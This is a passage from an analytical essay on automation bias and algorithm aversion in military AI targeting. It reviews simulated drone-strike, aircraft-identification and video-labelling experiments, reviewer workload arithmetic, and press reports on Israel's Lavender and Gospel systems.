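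Jovchevski and colleagues call it "weak" automation bias when a person fails to look for contrary evidence, and "strong" automation bias when a person sees that evidence and overrides it. They apply neither term if the evidence was out of practical reach, for example because the workload left no time to look for it. Most researchers would still call that overreliance, but the distinction is useful for assigning blame. An officer with a few seconds per target is not negligent for failing to open another database, and urging the officer to be more vigilant won't help.

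The form of the advice may also matter. In a flight-simulator study by Sarter and Schroeder, pilots handled ice on the aircraft with one of two aids. One identified where the ice was, and the other also recommended what to do. Wrong output from either aid made pilots perform worse than they did unaided, and wrong recommendations harmed performance more. Rovira and colleagues found much the same for command-and-control decisions. These findings give some experimental support to the ICRC's particular caution about software that recommends actions. However, Manzey and colleagues expected the same pattern and didn't find it. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students over-relied on the aid to a similar extent whether it only diagnosed the fault, also advised on repairs, or carried out the repairs once the student agreed.

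### Why better software can leave more errors uncaught

If a system is wrong in one case out of ten, an analyst who checks its output will find an error about once every ten checks. If an upgrade cuts the error rate to one in a hundred, each check takes as long as before but is a tenth as likely to find an error. Checking less often is then a sensible use of time, provided that a missed error does little harm. In targeting, most of the harm from a missed error may fall on the people in the building that is struck, who have no say in how often the analyst checks.

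Whether more errors get through depends on how far checking declines. In the notation used earlier, where p is the system's accuracy and w is the share of decisions that are still correct when the system is wrong, the share of all cases in which an AI error survives is

uncaught errors = (1 − p)(1 − w)

Suppose a system is wrong about 100 buildings in 1,000, and a careful reviewer catches 60 of those errors, leaving 40. An upgrade halves the system's errors to 50, but the reviewer, who now seldom finds any, catches only five. That leaves 45 errors, five more than before the upgrade.

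This effect is limited because reviewers can't miss more errors than the system makes. An upgrade that left fewer than 40 errors in the 1,000 would therefore improve on the old result even if the reviewer stopped checking altogether. The danger is greatest when a moderately good system becomes somewhat better and its reviewers had been catching errors. Reviewers in an army that already approves everything can hardly become less careful.

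There is evidence that people become less vigilant with systems that have worked well. In the earlier life-support studies, participants checked less if the aid had never failed during their training. Manzey and colleagues found that a failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of success did, which suggests that showing trainees a few failures is worthwhile. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up trust in their mammogram study. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were correct and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* also links automation bias to consistently accurate models.

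These findings on how carefully people check and how often they defer to the system make the arithmetic above realistic, but they don't show how often an upgrade increases the total number of uncaught errors. To find that out, a tester would have to let the same reviewers use the old and new versions, each for long enough to form habits, and then count the uncaught errors with each.

### Random advice in simulated drone strikes

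In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how far people would follow worthless advice. Participants flew 12 simulated drone missions. On each mission, they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. They then heard a robot's opinion, answered and rated their confidence again, and either fired a missile or withdrew.

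The robot did not process the images. It disagreed with the participant's first answer half the time, whether or not that answer was right. Participants didn't know this, although the robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. To make the task feel serious, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the destruction from a drone strike, and explained that letting enemies go would also lead to civilian deaths.

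In the first experiment, 135 undergraduates worked with either a life-sized robot in the room or a projection of it. In the second, 423 Americans worked online with an animated humanoid, a talking machine, or a machine that showed its verdicts as text.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
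| Identification correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Kept identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Went against first identification in the strike decision when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot's appearance hardly mattered. Its physical presence made no difference to people's choices, and people changed their minds in 65.1% of disagreements with the text-only machine, compared with 67.9% with the humanoid. They were less likely to change their minds if they had first seen civilians than if they had first seen enemies, so bad advice was more likely to stop people from firing than to lead them to fire.

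The drop in accuracy applies only to the half of the trials in which the robot disagreed. In the other half, people almost always kept their first answer, so accuracy across all of experiment 1 probably fell from about 72% to about 63%. People could still tell good advice from bad to some extent. If their first answers were equally accurate in both halves, the figures imply that when the robot disagreed, they gave up about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their incorrect ones.

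The 41.3% final accuracy in experiment 2 is harder to accept. If participants had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, about 45% of their final answers would have been correct. Holbrook and colleagues report that participants who were right reversed less often, which should have put the figure above 45%, so the reversal rate is safer to quote.

It is less clear that the participants were unreasonable. The photograph stayed on the screen but the symbol did not, so they could not check their answers and had only a faint memory to weigh against the robot's opinion. Their initial confidence averaged about 55 on a scale of 0 to 100. In experiment 2 they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Anyone who believed that should have sided with the robot in most disagreements, and nobody told participants which answers were right.

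Participants did have one clue, which was how often the robot disagreed with them. When two judges make independent errors on a two-way choice, they disagree half the time only if at least one of them is guessing. (If their accuracies are h and q, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement is (2h − 1)(2q − 1), which is zero only when h or q is one half.) A participant who noticed six disagreements in 12 could suspect that someone was guessing, but had little evidence of who it was. The best evidence came from trials where the participant felt sure and the robot disagreed. Participants did keep their answers more often when they felt sure. Those who kept their answer had started with an average confidence of about 66, compared with about 50 for those who changed it.

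The experiments show that people who are unsure, and who have no information about a machine's record, will readily assume that it is better than they are. This is a serious concern when systems are fielded to users who don't know their error rates. The experiments are weaker evidence that people ignore good reasons to doubt a machine, because participants had few such reasons. They also included no human adviser for comparison, so some of the effect may be the ordinary willingness of uncertain people to take a second opinion. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military identification, and they recommend testing people with relevant expertise.

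### A little knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) compared advice from an AI with advice from a person. It surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. A later study reused its task.

Participants used identifying features to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They first completed five practice rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback. Ten real rounds followed, the first five easier than the rest. In the real rounds, participants had either ten or seven seconds, and the aircraft's features were partly or wholly hidden.

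After each answer, the researchers randomly assigned the participant to one of nine conditions. In one, the participant got no advice and could not change the answer. In the other eight, the participant got right or wrong advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then switch answers. The researchers described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing it. The main measure was how often people switched.

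Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. This is far lower than Holbrook's 58% to 67%, partly because Horowitz and Kahn counted every round with advice, while Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements. If right and wrong advice were equally common, the advice would have agreed with the participant's first answer about half the time. If participants also almost never switched after agreement, they switched in roughly 46% of disagreements. The task was also difficult for them. They got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5.

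Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance to rise and then fall with people's background in AI, which they measured with a combined score for knowledge, familiarity and experience. They reasoned that people who know nothing about a technology tend to fear it, while people who know a little tend to overestimate how well they understand it. The results matched, with the predicted chance of switching answers after AI advice rising from 20% for people with the lowest scores to a peak of 25% for those in between, then falling to 16% for those with the highest scores.

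The switching rate alone can't show that a little knowledge makes people over-rely on AI, though it is often read that way, because it counts switches to the right answer and switches to the wrong one together. Better evidence comes from a separate analysis of participants who had done badly in practice. When they switched on an algorithm's advice, the switch corrected an error instead of introducing one about 50% of the time among those with the least AI background and nearly 70% of the time among those with the most. People who knew more about AI seem to have been better at choosing when to follow its advice.

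The effect is modest, and it comes from comparing different people, not from teaching anyone about AI. The researchers adjusted for age, gender and education, but other differences could still explain it. There is also little data at the top of the scale, since only 25 people answered both knowledge questions fully. The curve gives an army reason to be wary of an hour-long introduction to AI, but a separate trial is needed to test whether longer training would bring people past the peak.

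People in the study switched their answers most often for the well-tested human analyst and preferred the algorithm only when the adviser was still in training, so they did not treat AI advice as automatically superior. People who had done perfectly in practice switched about 20% of the time for a tested algorithm and 16% of the time for an untested one, so they took some account of both their own ability and what they knew about the adviser.

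### Advice from language models

Holbrook's robot gave people an answer about what an image had contained, but no reasons. A language model can supply a paragraph of reasons and can word a guess as confidently as a fact. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that this makes automation bias more likely, but the studies it reviews did not test the idea directly.

Doctors have accepted wrong advice from language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a state-of-the-art model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, the clinicians felt more confident and found the work less demanding,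 even in cases where they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. In about a third of cases, their confidence rose without justification. If military staff respond the same way, a commander who asks them whether they are sure would get a less useful answer when they have used the AI.

Whether people see the advice before or after forming their own answer may also matter. Holbrook's participants and those in the aircraft study had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, which gave them a view to defend. An analyst who opens an image with the boxes already drawn has no such view. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* comes closer to the analyst's situation, because the AI made its suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient and forming their ideas. That study, too, found a sign of overreliance.

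Tests that ask for an answer and then offer advice also can't reveal omission errors, because the system always gives advice. Omission errors may be the more important risk with language models. If a model summarises 40 intelligence reports and leaves out the one that describes the warehouse as a clinic, the summary will read as smoothly as a complete one, and the officer will see nothing to disagree with. A tester could measure this by planting a decisive report among the originals, giving officers a summary that omits it, and counting how many go back to the originals.

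An earlier randomised study with written cases also found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, although the model performed well on its own. The physicians would have done better if they had accepted whatever the model told them.

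## Rejecting correct advice, and what experiments with soldiers show

The physicians in the GPT-4 study underused good advice. This looks like algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named in a 2015 paper. They found that people who saw a forecasting algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it do better than a human forecaster.

The reviewer in the earlier example labels 80% of buildings correctly alone, and the system labels 90% correctly. A reviewer who ignores the system altogether will mislabel 200 buildings in 1,000. The deferential reviewer mislabelled 125, so ignoring the system leads to more errors than deferring to it, as long as the system stays accurate.

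Someone who ignores all of the software's advice decides just as well as before, so the software is wasted but the person's decisions don't get worse. Ignoring the advice does harm if the army has already relied on the expected benefit, for example by cutting staff.

People can also make worse decisions with advice than without it if they reject only one kind of advice. Analyst A, from the earlier example, wrongly flags 90 of 900 civilian buildings as military and misses 10 of 100 military ones. Suppose A gets a system with the same error rates and independent errors. A accepts all the system's military flags but rejects its civilian classifications of buildings that A has already flagged. A now wrongly flags 171 civilian buildings and misses one military one, so total errors rise from 100 to 172. Of the 90 civilian classifications that A rejected, 81 were correct.

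Kahn and colleagues observe that aversion gets less attention than automation bias, partly because current AI errors tend to look plausible and so seem likely to fool people. They also cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. But rejecting advice can also lead to action, as in their example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

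### West Point cadets and the aircraft task

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft identification task from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. A course director had emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course and offered a bonus of 0.1% of the course marks for taking part. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

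Either result was plausible beforehand. Officers who train for fast-moving battles might be more willing to hand decisions to a machine. But West Point also teaches all its cadets about AI, and the cadets can expect to depend on such systems in combat.

The main comparison used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide. Cadets switched from a right answer to a wrong one on an AI's advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These percentages understate the effect of wrong advice because the totals include rounds in which the advice was right. For the wrong-advice rounds alone, the researchers estimated error rates of 8.3% for cadets (95% CI 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%), after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI.

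So the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as respondents to the original survey, but the reason is less clear. The cadets knew more about AI: 14% answered both knowledge questions correctly, compared with 0.3% of the original respondents. Yet in the adjusted analysis, being a cadet significantly predicted whether someone would follow wrong advice, while AI background, trust in AI and practice accuracy did not. This counts against the idea that AI education made the difference, unless the education taught something that the questions didn't measure.

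Other differences could have contributed. The cadets were at a selective American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft is no easier now than in 2022, and that the average person still knows little about AI. Their reply addresses people's ability to do the task, but not their willingness to believe an adviser described as AI, which may well have changed in three years.

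One result does suggest that the cadets were using their judgement. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in training, whereas the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Making this distinction didn't help in the experiment, because both advisers were equally unreliable, but it would be sensible with real systems.

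Horowitz, who worked on both studies, sees the result as a sign that training could reduce automation bias. But in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), he says the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now." Like other tests that ask for an answer and then offer advice, the experiment can't reveal omission errors.

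### What the 44% figure counts

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the civilians'. They conclude that both groups were much more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce their algorithm aversion. If they are right, armies should worry more about algorithm aversion than about automation bias.

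The figure almost certainly doesn't show this, because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. A cadet who correctly identified a friendly aircraft and then heard the AI agree had no reason to switch, and so was counted as rejecting correct advice.

The reported total of 516 seems to cover every easy round with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed with the cadet. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each and got AI advice in about 44% of rounds, which comes to about 519 easy rounds with AI advice.

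The researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so it should have been right in about 258 of those rounds. They counted 229 of them as aversion. A real refusal requires a wrong first answer, so if all 229 were real refusals, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong at least 89% of the time. But the cadets had got 77% of the practice rounds right, and guessing would give 50%. The civilians would have to have been wrong about 90% of the time. Most of the "aversion" must therefore have come from people whose first answer was right.

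Subtraction gives a rough estimate for the other rounds. Of the roughly 258 rounds with correct advice, about 30 ended with a cadet switching to the right answer. If the cadets were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, they started with about 59 wrong answers and accepted roughly half of the corrections. The same calculation for the civilians gives about 80 corrections accepted out of 380, or one in five. The easy rounds were harder than practice, so neither rate is precise. The rates suggest that the cadets may have been less averse than the civilians, as Kahn and colleagues had predicted, although their own figures seemed to contradict this.

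The advice probably made the civilians less accurate overall, since they switched from right to wrong 143 times and from wrong to right only about 80 times. The cadets switched from right to wrong 20 times and from wrong to right about 30 times, a difference too small to show that the advice made them more accurate.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. Calling any of this aversion is also questionable, because advice that is right half the time on a two-way choice is no better than a coin toss, and a cadet who is right 77% of the time ought to ignore it. The experiment can show whether people check the advice they are given, but researchers would have to give them a good adviser to find out whether they undervalue it.

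### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler came closer to real targeting in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They reconstructed the interface of an AI decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to their project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants assess intelligence from either an AI or human analysts about a target, and the researchers test whether participants defer more to one source than the other.

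Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from an AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when they saw more detailed information. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) says the team found no evidence of automation bias in this setting, but notes that this is a single study with clear limitations. He complains that legal and ethical scholars have repeated the "rubber stamp" worry so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without being tested.

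He has a point about the lack of tests, and these experiments count against one version of the worry. If soldiers deferred to software because it seemed more objective than people, we would expect them to approve more of its strikes, but they approved fewer. The sample was large and the interface realistic, so this result is hard to dismiss as an effect seen only in students playing a game.

But an approval rate can't reveal over-reliance unless someone knows which advice was right. For example, if 60 of 100 proposed strikes rest on sound intelligence and 40 on mistakes, officers might approve 80 when they believe the source is a human analyst and 70 when they believe it is an AI. That ten-point gap could arise whether or not the officers can tell sound strikes from mistaken ones. The 70 strikes approved as AI advice might include all 60 sound ones and only ten mistaken ones. They might also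 include 42 sound ones and 28 mistaken ones, in which case the officers approved 70% of each kind and their review did nothing to separate the two.

A lower approval rate for the AI doesn't establish algorithm aversion either. If the analysts were more accurate than the software, preferring them would be good judgement. If the two were equally accurate, it would be a bias, but possibly one towards people rather than against machines. Carey Morewedge made this distinction in the title of a 2022 article, "Preference for Human, Not Algorithm Aversion". In signal detection terms, the Israeli participants seem to have set a higher threshold for approving strikes that software proposed. This would spare some civilians when the software was wrong and let some enemies escape when it was right.

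It is similarly hard to tell why the gap disappeared. According to a reader's summary beneath Bruce Schneier's post *AI for Military Support* (2026), officers in the second experiment saw three pieces of source data with each strike scenario. *Black Box Warfare* concludes that such features encourage more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's recommendations. Officers would also approve more AI-sourced strikes if the extra detail simply made the software look competent. Researchers could test which explanation is right by including source data that contradicts the recommendation in some scenarios and checking whether approval falls.

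The same reader reports that approval was higher among men, political conservatives and participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary. If so, an approval rate partly measures how willing someone is to strike at all. An experimenter can keep these differences from creating a false gap between human and AI advice by assigning the source at random, but that doesn't make approval a measure of accuracy.

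### Australian trainees and labelled video

The Australian experiments did have right and wrong answers. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, tested trainee officers from all three services at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played a gunner with a remotely operated weapon, 500 metres from colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The trainees watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached. They could shoot by clicking a mouse, but only after positively identifying hostile intent.

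In one set of clips, the stranger carried a rifle or a camera and wore military or civilian clothes. In the other, a man or woman carried a gun or a phone. A third of the clips had correct labels imitating those of a commercial computer-vision product, a third had incorrect labels, and a third had none. The researchers counted it as correct to shoot a person with a gun or rifle and to hold fire on a person with a phone or camera.

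In the first round, with 54 trainees, the labels had no significant effect. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need the labels, so they darkened and blurred it and tested another 27 trainees. The labels still had no significant effect.

| Share of correct decisions | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| No label | 78.2% | 66.7% |
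| Incorrect label | 75.9% | 72.2% |

(The paper attributes these figures to the rifle-and-camera clips alone, but they average to its overall accuracy for both sets.)

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that the hopes and fears about this kind of AI may be premature, at least where users can see well enough to trust their own eyes. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues go a little further and say that soldiers may under-rely on AI or actively disregard it. They suggest that people prefer the senses they have used all their lives to an unfamiliar tool.

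The trainees were sometimes wrong to trust their own eyes. The camera had an unusual shape, and many trainees mistook it for a weapon. The paper's statistical model estimates that they usually shot a stranger in military clothing who carried the camera, whether the label was right or wrong. When the label was wrong, they correctly held fire only 32% of the time in clear footage and 20% in blurred footage. The model's coefficients imply rates of about 35% and 16% when the label was correct.

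This conflicts with the paper's own description of trainees who hesitated to pull the trigger. For clear footage, the paper reports that 96% of decisions were correct when the right choice was to hold fire, and 69% when it was to shoot. These figures fit the model only if they mean that 96% of the decisions to hold fire were correct, and 69% of the decisions to shoot. With that reading, the fit is close, and the figures imply that the trainees fired in about two-thirds of the clips when only half called for it.

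A correct label could therefore have helped most with the camera clips, but the experiments were poorly suited to detecting that benefit. The model assumes that labels had a similar influence whatever the stranger carried, so it could miss a benefit confined to the camera. Only about 54 viewings in the clear round and 27 in the blurred one combined the camera with a correct label, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

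Accusing the trainees of algorithm aversion would also be unfair, because the labels were wrong as often as they were right, and the researchers had warned that they might be wrong. Many trainees reported that they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues described a similar reaction, but their participants gave up on an algorithm that was better than the alternative, whereas the labels in the Australian study were useless. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend setting the accuracy to 80% in future, which would be a much better test.

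The trainees were poor judges of how the labels affected their decisions. With blurred footage, they said that incorrect labels had affected their decisions negatively in 45% of cases, yet their accuracy with those labels was no worse. They were also overwhelmingly confident in their choices, even when they were wrong, and were more confident with blurred footage than with clear footage. An army that relied on soldiers' accounts of whether software had misled them could therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

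### Why the results differ

At face value, these experiments conflict with those on civilians. Holbrook's civilian participants changed their answers most of the time when a robot disagreed. The cadets seldom followed wrong advice, the Israelis preferred human sources, and the AI had no detectable effect on the Australians.

| Experiment | Participants | Accuracy of the advice | What they could check it against | Main result |
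|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | American students and online volunteers | Unrelated to the truth | A memory of a 650-millisecond image | Reversed 58% to 67% of answers when the robot disagreed |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Adults in nine countries | Right half the time | Partly or wholly hidden aircraft features | Switched in 23% of rounds with advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | West Point cadets | Right half the time | Aircraft features and a guide (easy rounds) | Followed wrong advice in about 8% of wrong-advice rounds |
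| *Black Box Warfare* | Israeli military personnel | Not part of the approval measure | Intelligence about the target, more detailed in some cases | Approved fewer strikes when AI was the source |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Australian trainee officers | Right half the time when shown | A 20-second video | Labels had no significant effect |

The results conflict partly because they were measured differently. Holbrook's percentages cover only disagreements, whereas the cadets' 8% also includes rounds in which the AI repeated the cadet's own mistake. A fairer comparison is the share of correct first answers that people gave up when the AI contradicted them. That share was about 53% in Holbrook's first experiment. For the civilians in the aircraft task, it was between 18%, if all their first answers were right, and about 35%, if they were as accurate as during practice. For the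 cadets, it was between 8% and 10%. The differences are still large, but all three groups gave up some correct answers when the AI contradicted them.

The evidence available to people probably explains much of the remaining difference, since people who have something to check need an adviser less. Holbrook's participants had only a faint memory, while the cadets had an image and a guide to interpreting it, and the Australians had 20 seconds of video. The aircraft studies offer modest support for this explanation, as switching was about three percentage points more common in the harder rounds of the original survey.

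Knowing one's own ability may matter too. In the aircraft task, the average cadet learned from practice feedback that they were good at it, while the average civilian learned that they were barely better than chance, so the civilians had more reason to defer to the AI. Horowitz and Kahn cite a 2022 study by Chong and colleagues in which people's self-confidence was the main influence on whether they accepted an AI's advice. This would fit the Australians, who were sure of themselves and ignored the labels. It explains less of the gap between cadets and civilians, which remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

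High stakes alone don't seem to explain the military results. Research on algorithm aversion finds that people become warier of algorithms as a decision gets more serious, and the Israeli results fit this, because the AI lost most approval when the expected collateral damage was high. But Holbrook's team also tried to make the task feel serious, and participants still deferred to the AI. The difference may come from the options participants had. An Israeli participant who doubted the AI could decline the strike, but for Holbrook's participants withdrawing could also lead to civilian deaths, so doubt didn't point to a safe choice. All of these experiments used simulated stakes, with no real lives at risk.

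The order in which participants answered and saw the advice doesn't clearly explain the different results either. Holbrook's participants answered first, so they had a view to defend, yet they deferred the most. The Australians saw the labels from the start, and the labels had no detectable effect on them. Order may still matter within a given task, but none of these studies varied it.

Training is the remaining possible explanation, and the one armies would most like to accept, but none of these experiments assigned some soldiers to training and others to none. The cadets and the Australian trainees were also students, mostly with no combat experience. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the work with sergeants and mid-career officers, who may respond differently.

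The experiments also did not test the kind of system working analysts are most likely to face, one that is usually right and that they have used for months. In the aircraft and video studies, the advice was wrong half the time, and an attentive person could notice this within a few minutes. The life-support studies found that people check less when a system has never failed them. An analyst whose software has been right about the last 200 warehouses has much less reason to doubt it than an Australian trainee who has just seen a system mislabel a camera.

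## Speed, volume and the rules of the workplace

An analyst whose software has been right about the last 200 warehouses may come to trust it too much and stop checking its results. Even without this bias, an analyst can stop checking if results arrive faster than anyone could check them.

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. If an independent check takes 20 minutes, because the analyst has to open the original imagery and look for records that contradict the label, checking the day's list takes 333 hours. That would require about 42 people working eight-hour shifts with no breaks or other duties. At 20 seconds a target, one person could clear the list in under six hours.

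Armies have come close to such volumes. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) recounts that Herzi Halevi, then Israel's chief of staff, told the cabinet about 48 hours into the war in Gaza that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. But targets struck in a day may have been reviewed over a much longer period. One analyst could check 1,000 targets in about two months in peacetime, and the army could then attack all of them on the first day of a war. Time for review runs short once the army has used up its prepared list and needs new targets during the fighting.

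### How review becomes approval

Bode (2025) notes in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that many armed forces, including those of Japan and the United Kingdom, struggle to recruit and keep personnel, and see AI as a way to make up the shortage. An army that buys software to save staff is unlikely to hire 42 people to check it. If the number of reviewers stays the same while the software produces more candidates, reviewers have less time for each one.

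| Reviewers on eight-hour shifts | Time per target at 1,000 targets a day |
|---|---|
| 42 | 20 minutes |
| 10 | 4.8 minutes |
| 5 | 2.4 minutes |
| 1 | 29 seconds |

If ten reviewers refused to hurry, they would check 240 targets on the first day and leave 760 waiting. After a week the backlog would be 5,320. Many of those targets would have moved by then, and the commander would probably blame the reviewers.

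Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, predict that overloaded staff will improvise, because asking for help fails when everyone is overloaded and giving up goes against military culture. Staff may bundle many AI recommendations into one decision, or accept recommendations without following the checking procedure. They may also change the system's settings without permission, for example so that it shows less information about each case or handles more cases by itself.

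Checking a sample of a bundled target list can show whether the list is good on average, but it can't protect the people whom nobody checked. Suppose a reviewer receives a list of 50 targets, five of them wrong, and has time to check five chosen at random. There is a 58% chance that all five checked targets will be correct, and the reviewer will then approve the list with all five errors still in it.

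Shortcuts tend to become routine because each one relieves the pressure. Hill and Gerras compare the process to an episode of the sitcom *I Love Lucy*, in which two women wrapping chocolates on a conveyor belt fall behind and hide the surplus in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders a faster belt. A headquarters that counts only completed reviews could likewise assume its staff are keeping up and give them more work.

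Their argument draws on psychology and two quotations from Israeli officers, not on measurements of staff at work. They conclude that human approval throughout the process will create dangerous delays in high-intensity war, and that remedies for those delays will make the decisions worse. This conclusion is strongest where nobody on one's own side can slow the pace of decisions.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish time pressure that is inherent in a situation from time pressure that superiors create. A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, and superiors cannot extend that time. AI might detect a launch sooner, but officers would still have to rule out a rare, catastrophic false alarm, which could use up the minutes gained. In Gaza, press reports suggest that commanders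 created much of the pressure by expecting staff to keep up with the software, since a 20-second deadline was not necessary for a suspect who came home every night.

Concern for their careers can also push people towards approval. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an officer who overrides the system risks personal blame if the override goes wrong, while one who lets a bad recommendation through can blame the AI. Suppose an officer correctly believes that a recommendation has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the officer rejects it, there is a 70% chance of losing a genuine target and having to explain why. An officer who cared mainly about avoiding blame would approve it, even without overestimating the software.

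### What officers reported about Lavender and Gospel

Most public information about Israel's targeting software comes from investigations by +972 Magazine and its Israeli sister publication, Local Call. The best known, *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), draws on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in the war.

The officers said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. In earlier wars, the army had bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and an officer had first built the case against each one by hand. After Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, it reportedly treated every member of Hamas's military wing as a target who could be bombed at home, whatever their rank. The list grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands, and at its peak Lavender marked 37,000 people.

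At first, staff used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham, they checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved Lavender's lists wholesale, and officers no longer had to examine the underlying intelligence or ask why the software had chosen someone. A senior officer identified as B. described spending 20 seconds on each target to confirm that the target was a man. The army assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake, since the military wings have no female members. A strike still depended on an estimate of civilian harm.

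Accounts of Gospel, which proposes buildings, are similar. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite a source who described staff going through its proposals "according to a checklist", with no time to examine a target in depth. The source said staff felt that superiors judged them by how many targets they generated. The army said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days. Amoroso and colleagues cite a rate of 100 targets a day for automated target generation, which would have supplied only 3,500 of those. The number of strikes is therefore a poor guide to how many targets the software proposed.

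Israel denies much of this. In a reply to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently.

The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained. In it, the commander of an Israeli military AI centre described software that ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants, and said that the unit chose the threshold. But the commander's example was from 2021, so the lecture doesn't establish what officers did with the rankings in 2023.

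The statement about verification concerns what the directives require, whereas the officers were describing what happened. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) suggests that the accounts could be reconciled if the army intended Lavender as a store of intelligence but used it to validate targets. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, finds that the evidence points more to speed than to accuracy, but that outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

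Even if the reported accuracy of 90% is right, it applies only to the list that staff sampled. For a sample of 300, the margin of error would be about three and a half percentage points, small enough to judge that list's average quality. But B. said that on days when officers ran out of targets, they attacked people with lower ratings, while superiors shouted for more targets. Suppose 10,000 people had ratings above the original threshold, and 90% of them were correctly marked. If lowering the threshold added another 10,000 people, of whom 60% were correctly marked, the full list would be 75% accurate. On a day when officers chose targets only from the new names, about 40% of the strikes would be aimed at people who had been wrongly marked.

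The standard for a correct identification also changed. B. said the army sometimes defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and that Lavender then marked police officers and civil defence workers. A source who had worked with the team that trained the system said its training data also included civil defence workers. An analyst could confirm that such a person was affiliated with Hamas's government without establishing that the person was a fighter.

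The reports also don't give an error rate for the slower process that Lavender replaced. Analysts building cases by hand make mistakes too, so the 10% figure doesn't show that the software was less accurate than they were. But those analysts could not have built cases against 37,000 people during the fighting. Without the software, the army might have attacked far fewer people, and misidentified far fewer, even if its analysts were no more accurate.

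### An operator's error or an order

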